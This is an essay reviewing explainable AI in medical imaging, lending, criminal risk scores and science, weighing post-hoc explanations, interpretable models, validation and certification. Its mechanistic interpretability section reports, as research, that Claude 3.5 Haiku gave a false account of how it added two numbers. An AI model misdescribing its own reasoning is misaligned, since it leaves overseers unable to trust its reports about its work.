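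Only six studies directly tested whether explanations stop clinicians from accepting wrong predictions. Two found that explanations helped, two found that they did harm, and the others found mixed results or no effect. In one of the studies that found harm, clinicians followed 86% of deliberately wrong predictions. Ud Din and colleagues note that both studies that found a benefit used explanations designed to make clinicians question the advice, for instance by presenting contrasting arguments.

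The lung CT paper reports one of the largest gains. With Grad-CAM maps, three radiologists' accuracy rose from 96.7% to 99.9%, and their reading time fell by about a quarter. But they always read the scans without the maps first, so some of the improvement may have come from seeing the same scans twice.

Doctors' preferences are a poor guide to which explanations protect patients. Wagner and Schlippe (2026) surveyed 33 physicians in *A User-Centric Analysis of Explainability in AI-Based Medical Image Diagnosis*. The physicians gave their highest ratings for clarity, completeness, speed and usefulness to a box around the finding combined with a written report. Yet across all the kinds of explanation tested, half of the participants trusted false diagnoses.

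### Interpretable models for mammograms

Some researchers have built the explanation into the model, so that it also covers what a finding looks like. Barnett and colleagues (2021), a Duke University team that included Rudin, designed a network to assess masses that a radiologist has already located on a mammogram. A mass with a smooth edge is usually harmless, while one with spikes radiating from it is more likely to be cancer. Like the prototype network for identifying birds, their network compares parts of the new image with prototypes and adds up the similarities. This gives a score for each type of edge, and the network combines those scores to estimate the chance that the mass is malignant.

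Radiologists outlined the relevant areas on some of the training images, and the training procedure penalised the network for relying on anything outside them. This reduces the risk that the network relies on a shortcut, such as a marker in the corner of an image. The network classified edges as accurately as a black box trained on the same images.

AsymMirai (Donnelly and colleagues, 2024) simplifies Mirai, a black box that predicts a woman's risk of breast cancer over the next five years. Radiologists often look for differences between the two breasts. AsymMirai keeps the layers of Mirai that process each image, but compares the left and right breasts place by place and bases the risk on the largest difference, so a radiologist can see which area produced the score. Donnelly and colleagues compared the two models on mammograms from Emory University's hospitals.

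| Prediction | Mirai's AUC | AsymMirai's AUC |
|---|---|---|
| Cancer within one year | 0.84 | 0.79 |
| Cancer within five years | 0.71 | 0.66 |

A simple comparison of the two breasts accounts for much of Mirai's predictive power, but the simplification lowers the AUC by 0.05 for both predictions.

In both models, as in the bird network, ordinary layers still determine which patches count as similar. The network may treat patches that look alike to a radiologist as very different, and patches that look different as similar. Hoffmann and colleagues (2021) showed that traces of JPEG compression, which people hardly notice, could change which images a prototype network treated as similar. This matters because hospitals process and compress images differently, and Zech's networks could detect such differences. A radiologist who reads "this edge looks like that one" may assume the network compared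 the spikes when it actually compared image quality.

It is also unclear whether prototypes help doctors more than heat maps do. *Assessing the Real-World Utility of Explainable AI for Arousal Diagnostics* (2025) describes an experiment by Prinster and colleagues in which radiologists were more accurate and more receptive to the advice when explanations marked features of the image than when they used prototypes. In one study that Ud Din and colleagues reviewed, prototype explanations made clinicians more confident in both correct and incorrect predictions.

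### The case for validation

In *The false hope of current approaches to explainable artificial intelligence in health care*, Ghassemi, Oakden-Rayner and Beam (2021) argued that thorough validation can protect patients but explanations of single cases can't. A heat map marks a region that contains both useful and useless information, so the doctor has to guess which information the network used. She is likely to assume it was the sign she would have used herself. The explanation method can also make mistakes that a doctor can't detect from a single map. A plausible map may therefore reassure a doctor about a wrong diagnosis.

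They think developers and auditors can still use explanations to look for patterns across many cases, as DeGrave's team did with the COVID-19 networks. For decisions about patients, they want developers to test the whole system thoroughly on patients from different places and groups.

The later evidence mostly supports them. Heat maps weren't a reliable sign of errors in the tests by Chapagai and colleagues, and they did little to protect clinicians from biased models in Jabbour's study. But validation has gaps too. A network that detects chest drains could pass a test at every hospital unless someone reports the results separately for patients without drains. Validating a cut-off at one hospital also gives little evidence that it will work at the next. Validation therefore needs to be more careful and include tests at each new site, and explanations can help by suggesting which groups of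 patients to test.

A radiologist can learn from validation how often the system is right about similar patients at a given level of confidence, but not whether it is right about the patient in front of her. Heat maps have not been shown to provide even that much information.

A Swedish trial of AI-supported breast screening is an example of justification by outcome. Gommers and colleagues reported its full results in *The Lancet* in January 2026. The trial randomly assigned about 106,000 women to standard screening, in which two radiologists read each mammogram, or to screening supported by AI. In the AI group, the system scored each examination's risk from 1 to 10, and one radiologist read most of the mammograms while two read those with the highest risk.

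| | Two radiologists without AI | Radiologists with AI |
|---|---|---|
| Share of cancers detected at screening | 73.8% | 80.5% |

AI support didn't increase the number of false alarms, and interim results showed a 44% reduction in the radiologists' reading workload. Cancers that appeared between screenings were 12% less common in the AI group, but the difference was not statistically significant. The trial hasn't shown whether fewer women die with AI support, and some of the extra cancers detected might never have caused harm.

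The radiologists saw the risk score and marks on suspicious masses and calcium deposits, but no explanation of either. The trial tested the whole arrangement, including the change in who read which mammograms, so it can't show how much the marks contributed. It does show that an AI system can improve cancer detection in a large screening programme without explaining its scores. The result applies to that system, used in that way on that population. A hospital with different scanners or a new version of the software would need its own evidence.

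### What US law requires clinicians to be able to review

Malcom and Smith report that the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) has called for developers to make the logic of AI models transparent or explainable so that clinicians can review it. The legal requirement is narrower. A 2016 amendment to the Federal Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act exempts some software that supports medical decisions from FDA regulation as a medical device. One condition is that clinicians can independently review the basis for the software's recommendations and don't have to rely primarily on them.

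Software that analyses medical images can't qualify for this exemption, however well it explains its output. The exclusion is in the Act itself, so the FDA's January 2026 revision of its guidance on the exemption didn't change it. A company that sells a network for reading X-rays therefore can't avoid regulation by adding a heat map, and the Act doesn't require one. The FDA regulates the product as a medical device and assesses whether it is safe and effective for its intended use.

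## Whether a decision can be justified without interpreting the model

The Swedish screening trial gives hospitals a reason to rely on an AI system whose scores nobody can explain. Such a reason is a justification, while an explanation describes how the system produced its output. Hatherley, Aastrup Munch and Bjerring (2025), in *In defence of post-hoc explanations in medical AI*, illustrate the difference with a manager who rejects a technical improvement because it might affect his own role, but says there is no budget for it. If money is short, he has given a good justification but a false explanation. Someone who believed the explanation and found the money would still not change his decision.

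### Why Rudin thinks explanations must be wrong

Rudin's argument against post-hoc explanations of high-stakes decisions has three steps:

1. An explanation that was completely faithful to the model would equal the model, so nobody would need the original.
2. Any simpler explanation must therefore be wrong for some inputs.
3. A user who can't tell when the explanation is wrong can't trust it, and so can't trust the model either.

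Rudin uses "explanation" to mean a second model that reproduces most of a black box's behaviour. In that sense, the first two steps are hard to dispute. The toy lender's three-neuron network has thirteen weights and constants, and the four-row table of its risks reproduces its outputs exactly. Rudin would say that the network was already interpretable and that the lender could use the table instead.

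But an account of a single decision doesn't have to reproduce the model. For example, the toy lender's refused applicant has a risk of 0.50, and paying off her debt would lower it to 0.20. This account is true but incomplete, since it covers nobody else. Rudin separately objects that an explanation can omit so much that it makes no sense, as with the heat maps for the husky and the flute. That is a fair criticism of some explanations, but not of every explanation that is simpler than its model.

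For the third step, Rudin imagines an explanation model that agrees with the original model 90% of the time. She argues that if a tenth of the explanations are wrong, nobody can trust any of them. But a lender with 1,000 applicants can run both models on every application, find the 100 or so cases where they disagree, and withhold those explanations. The error rate matters much less if the lender can locate the errors this way. However, the check compares only outputs, so the lender still can't tell whether the other 900 or so explanations name the features the original model used.

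Distrusting the explanation also doesn't require distrusting the model. A hospital with good trial results has evidence for the model that doesn't depend on any explanation. Rudin has a stronger practical argument, which is that a developer who adds an unreliable explanation model to a faulty model has to troubleshoot two models instead of one.

### An explanation that gives race as the reason

Rudin thinks a more important problem is that an explanation can match the model's predictions while using different features. Most models that predict reoffending use age and criminal history but not race, which is correlated with both in the datasets she describes. A surrogate could therefore imitate such a model fairly well with a rule that predicts an arrest because the person is Black. The rule would misdescribe the model and confuse a judge or defendant who relied on it.

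Rudin thinks the news organisation ProPublica made this mistake when it accused COMPAS, a score used in US courts, of racial bias. ProPublica fitted a linear model that included race, and concluded that COMPAS depended on race even after allowing for age and criminal history. She replies that COMPAS seems to be nonlinear and may not use race at all.

A linear model can attribute a difference in scores to group membership even when the score depends only on age. Suppose the score is 9 points at age 20 and 3 points at ages 30 and 40. In one group, half the people are 20 and half are 40, so the average score is 6. In the other, everyone is 30, so the average score is 3. Both groups have an average age of 30, so a linear adjustment for age leaves the 3-point difference unchanged, and the model attributes it to group membership.

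This reply defends COMPAS only against the charge that it uses race. A model that is never given race can still make more mistakes about one group than another, and an auditor can measure the difference from the predictions and outcomes without any explanation of the model.

Rudin proposes calling such approximations "summaries of predictions" or "trends" rather than explanations. This would help with surrogates fitted to many cases, because a judge who read that scores tended to be higher for one racial group would be less likely to assume that race was an input. The new names suit counterfactuals less well, since a counterfactual describes what the model itself does with a particular input. A US lender also couldn't cite a trend as its reason for refusing credit, because its refusal letters must give factors it actually considered or scored.

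Lipton warns that explanations can also mislead because of how they are chosen. A developer who tries several methods and keeps the one users like best is selecting for plausibility, perhaps without meaning to deceive anyone. Lipton compares this with hiring and university admissions, where crediting applicants with "leadership" or "originality" has disguised discrimination. User ratings are a poor safeguard. In an experiment by Bansal and colleagues, participants rated the model's help more highly when it came with explanations, even though the explanations did not significantly improve people's accuracy.

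### Explanations as idealised models

Scientists often learn from models they know are false. The ideal gas law treats gas particles as if they never interacted, yet it describes real gases well at low pressure and high temperature. *SIDEs* (Sullivan, 2024) describes the philosopher Will Fleisher's argument that LIME works in a similar way. LIME's linear formula misrepresents a neural network, but it is simple, picks out the features that made a difference, and focuses on the pattern behind one decision. If a false model can help people understand a gas, then being false isn't enough to disqualify a model of a network.

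This is a good answer to the claim that every inexact explanation is worthless, but it doesn't show that LIME's errors are harmless. Sullivan gives an example of a harmful simplification. In 2021 the Dutch health institute RIVM modelled nitrogen pollution as if deposits from roads spread only 5 km, while deposits from farms travelled much further. This saved computation but put too much blame on farms.

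Sullivan applies a theory of idealisation under which a model may distort only what makes no difference to the result. The ideal gas law meets this condition at low pressure, because the interactions it leaves out hardly matter. Sullivan finds that leading attribution methods and counterfactual explanations often don't meet it.

An explanation can fail by misstating what made the difference to a decision. For example, the second toy lender uses only debt, so an explanation that attributes one of its refusals to a late payment is wrong.

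Páez is more doubtful about comparing these explanations with scientific ones. *The Pragmatic Turn in Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI)* (2020) argues that current AI explanations are too different from those that philosophers of science study, so an account of how people understand models shouldn't depend on them. But Páez also accepts that a false representation can aid understanding, a view that Hatherley and colleagues quote in their defence of post-hoc methods.

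### The defence from medicine

Hatherley and colleagues concede that post-hoc explanations only approximate a black box, but argue that the explanations can still help clinicians predict how the output would change with different inputs, make more accurate decisions and justify those decisions to others. They cite an experiment in which radiologists looking for lung lesions were 4.7 percentage points more accurate with heat maps than with the black box alone.

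The evidence that explanations improve accuracy is weaker across many experiments. Haag's analysis of 33 studies found that adding explanations to advice brought only a small average benefit. An accurate account of how a model reached its output doesn't show that the output is right, so the argument about justification also needs other support.

Hatherley and colleagues therefore want to combine post-hoc explanations with "institutional explanations", an idea from Theunissen and Browning (2022). *Putting explainable AI in context* argues that explaining each decision and relying on accuracy alone both have limitations. An institutional explanation tells doctors how the developers designed the system, what they did to avoid bias and how they worked with its intended users. Hatherley and colleagues would add information about the system's reliability, training data and known weaknesses. The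 proposal is sensible, but much of the justification would then come from the institution's evidence, and that justification would remain if the hospital removed the heat map.

The philosopher Alex John London argued in 2019 that medicine should put accuracy ahead of explanation because doctors already rely on treatments whose mechanisms they don't understand. Afroogh, Ahmed and colleagues give the example of acetaminophen (paracetamol) in *Beyond Explainable AI (XAI)* (2026). Doctors have used it safely for decades based on clinical tests, although researchers still don't fully understand how it works.

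The comparison with drugs supports relying on AI systems that have passed equally demanding tests. It gives less support to relying on a network tested only on old scans from the hospitals that supplied its training data. A network's performance can also change with the scanner or the next software update, whereas a tablet has the same ingredients at every hospital. The comparison is harder to apply to lending. A patient mainly wants the drug to work, but a refused applicant also wants to know whether the lender treated her fairly, which the model's overall accuracy doesn't show.

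### Whether people face a lower standard

Critics of black-box models may hold machines to a higher standard than people. Zerilli and colleagues raised this possibility in a 2019 paper on transparency in human and algorithmic decisions, and Hatherley and colleagues make the same charge. Experts' explanations often don't match how they reached their judgements, and can be biased or encourage overconfidence, yet patients and colleagues rely on them. *In Defence of Post-hoc Explainability* (2024) treats the gap between performing well and explaining well as a basic feature of expertise. Afroogh and colleagues give the example of a person who says he chose a seat for its comfort or lighting when the real cause was his handedness.

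One reply is that people can answer questions and take responsibility. An applicant's lawyer can ask a loan officer why she approved somebody with more debt, and her employer can discipline her if she lied. Giving a reason also puts pressure on her to treat the next similar applicant the same way, whereas a SHAP score doesn't commit anyone to how later applicants are treated.

This reply is strongest when nobody takes responsibility for the model's decisions. But the lender that chose the model can still do so, and courts can hold the lender to the reasons it gives in its letters. Models are also easier to test than people in one respect, because an auditor can submit the same application to a model a thousand times, changing one detail each time, while a loan officer would soon notice.

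The double-standard charge doesn't refute Rudin's main argument, because she compares black boxes with interpretable models, not with people. If an interpretable model predicts equally well, the opacity of human judgement is no reason to prefer the black box. The charge is stronger when no such model exists. Lipton warns that using transparent models to win doctors' trust in the short term could get in the way of better health care. He advises developers to check that a demand for transparency isn't just an institution's bias against new methods.

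### Certification instead of explanation

Afroogh and colleagues argue that developers should stop trying to explain black-box models to end users and instead have experts certify the models' performance. They propose standard tests for each field, panels of expert reviewers, records of accuracy in different settings, and ways for other qualified experts to challenge the results. Patients already rely on prescriptions because they trust their doctors and pharmacists, and end users could similarly rely on certified AI because they trust the experts who certified it.

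Part of their case is a dilemma. If a second model explains the black box completely, the black box was interpretable and didn't need explaining. If the explanation is incomplete, they argue, a third model must explain how the second relates to the first, a fourth must explain the third, and so on forever. The second half isn't convincing. A map that omits footpaths doesn't need another map to explain it, as long as the user knows the footpaths are missing.

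If an explanation doesn't describe the model, an expert's approval only makes it more persuasive. This is a reason to test the model's output directly rather than have experts check its explanations. Experiments in which explanations failed to stop people from accepting wrong advice also support direct testing.

Certification can show that a system works well on the kinds of cases experts tested. A refused loan applicant would still need access to her data and some account of the decision to find out whether the lender's file on her contains an error.

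### Opaque models in black hole imaging

Doboszewski and Elder (2026), in *Black Boxes in Black Hole Imaging*, examine when scientists can rely on a model without understanding it. The Event Horizon Telescope combines signals from radio telescopes around the world. The data are sparse and noisy, so many different images fit them, and software must use extra assumptions to choose one. The work is also slow, and the team did not publish its image from the 2018 observations of the black hole in the galaxy M87 until 2024. Machine learning could speed this up.

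Doboszewski and Elder set four conditions:

- The training data must cover a wide range of physically reasonable possibilities.
- Researchers must keep track of the biases that their choices introduce.
- They must first test the method on a problem where other methods have already given results.
- If they use the method beyond such problems, its results must agree with those of independent methods.

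The first three conditions are enough when scientists repeatedly observe a familiar black hole at a familiar resolution. If either is new, they also need the fourth. Doboszewski and Elder see little reason to demand interpretable models when the relevant conditions hold.

In one example from cosmology, a machine learning model used the properties of a single galaxy to estimate the density of matter in a simulated universe to within about 10%. But a model trained on one family of simulations failed on another.

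Conclusions drawn from a more transparent method can also be poorly justified. PRIMO produced an image of M87's black hole that was about twice as sharp as the original, using a technique that researchers don't generally consider opaque. It learned from simulations how coarse and fine details are related, and used this to fill in details too small for the telescope to resolve. Doboszewski and Elder don't consider conclusions from those details reliable, because no independent evidence confirms them. PRIMO's settings also relied partly on a mass estimate from the original image, so agreement between the two images is weaker evidence than it seems.

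Lenders would find some of these conditions hard to meet. They have no established results for the applicants they refused. A refused applicant may also be entitled to reasons even if the prediction is right, whereas an astronomer only needs an accurate image.

### Models that expose their reasoning

Leonelli (2026), in *Beyond Post-hoc Explanation*, proposes putting a readable model in charge of the decision. Rudin's advice assumes that an institution can choose an interpretable model, but Leonelli points out that nobody can replace a large language model with a decision tree. His "Glassbox Framework" therefore combines a language model with a Bayesian network, which is a diagram of variables connected by stated probabilities. A decision about welfare benefits would work roughly as follows:

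1. Experts and legal authorities choose the variables, such as employment, income and residency, and specify how they are related.
2. A language model reads the claimant's documents and proposes a value for each variable.
3. The Bayesian network calculates the probability that the claimant is eligible. If the proposed values conflict, it sends the language model back to check the documents.
4. A language model puts the result into words, and the full calculation remains available for an appeal.

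Leonelli argues that challenging a LIME or SHAP explanation isn't the same as challenging the model, because a separate procedure produced the explanation. In the Glassbox design, a claimant could challenge a specific value or assumption that affected the result. For example, if the language model misclassified "I help at my sister's café" as paid work, she could find that entry and ask the agency to correct it.

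The framework is a proposal, and Leonelli identifies several unsolved problems. The hardest is turning ordinary language into the network's fixed variables. The language model that does this is still a black box, and the one that puts the result into words could misdescribe it. The design also can't use facts its variables leave out. That may be desirable when the law specifies who is eligible, but would be a serious limitation when reading a scan.

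### Studying the network's own computation

Mechanistic interpretability is another way to keep an accurate network. In the 2025 paper *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, researchers at Anthropic used it to study individual answers from the language model Claude 3.5 Haiku. They replaced parts of the network with a more readable approximation and traced how its components affected one another. In one test, they prompted the model for the capital of the state containing Dallas. The model first activated components representing Texas and then answered "Austin". When the researchers replaced the Texas components with ones for California, the answer changed to "Sacramento".

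This is stronger evidence than a heat map, because the researchers changed an intermediate step and observed the effect on the answer. The method can also show that a model's written explanation is false. When Claude added two numbers, one part of the network estimated the approximate total while another worked out the last digit. But when the researchers asked how it had done the sum, Claude said it had carried the one, the method taught in school.

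The method gave the researchers satisfying insight into only about a quarter of the prompts they tried. Even then, it captured only part of the computation, and a short prompt could take hours of human work. A lender couldn't use it to explain thousands of loan refusals. OpenAI's sparse models allow more complete explanations, but only of very simple behaviours. In the Pando experiment, methods that used a model's internals helped modestly at best.

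Afroogh and colleagues think this research mainly helps developers correct mistakes, detect harmful requests and steer a model's behaviour. It weakens the claim that nobody can study the reasons inside a black box, but it can't yet routinely explain individual decisions.

### Checking, contesting and learning

An imperfect explanation can help a developer check a model. If a heat map suggests a shortcut, she can test for it directly, as DeGrave's team did by swapping markers. Rudin's argument about error rates is weakest here, because the developer uses the explanation only to decide what to test. Certification and the conditions for black hole imaging also help with checking a model, since they concern whether it is reliable.

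A person contesting a decision needs more than evidence that the model is usually right. Lipton argues that an explanation given to them should make claims that could be proved false, and offer a way to change the decision if they are. Rudin's race example matters most here, because a defendant could waste an appeal disputing a reason the model never used.

Rudin also points out that the COMPAS score doesn't account for how serious the current crime is, so judges have to adjust for that themselves. She suspects that many don't know this. A list of the model's inputs would reveal the omission, but a judge would still have to decide how much to raise or lower the estimated risk, which is difficult without knowing how the model weighs those inputs.

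Oh and Jin (2026), in *Reliability, Faithfulness, and the Limits of Post-hoc Explanations of Opaque Scientific Models*, argue that scientists can't establish how the world works from even a perfectly faithful explanation of a perfectly reliable model. Neither correct predictions nor a faithful explanation shows that the model reaches its answers through the same causes that operate in the world. A detailed account of the network's internal circuits doesn't solve this, because it still describes only the network.

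Interpretable models have the same limitation. In one case, readable rules linked asthma to a lower risk of death from pneumonia. The pattern in the hospital records was real, but the researchers needed to know how the hospitals treated patients with asthma to see that asthma wasn't protecting them.
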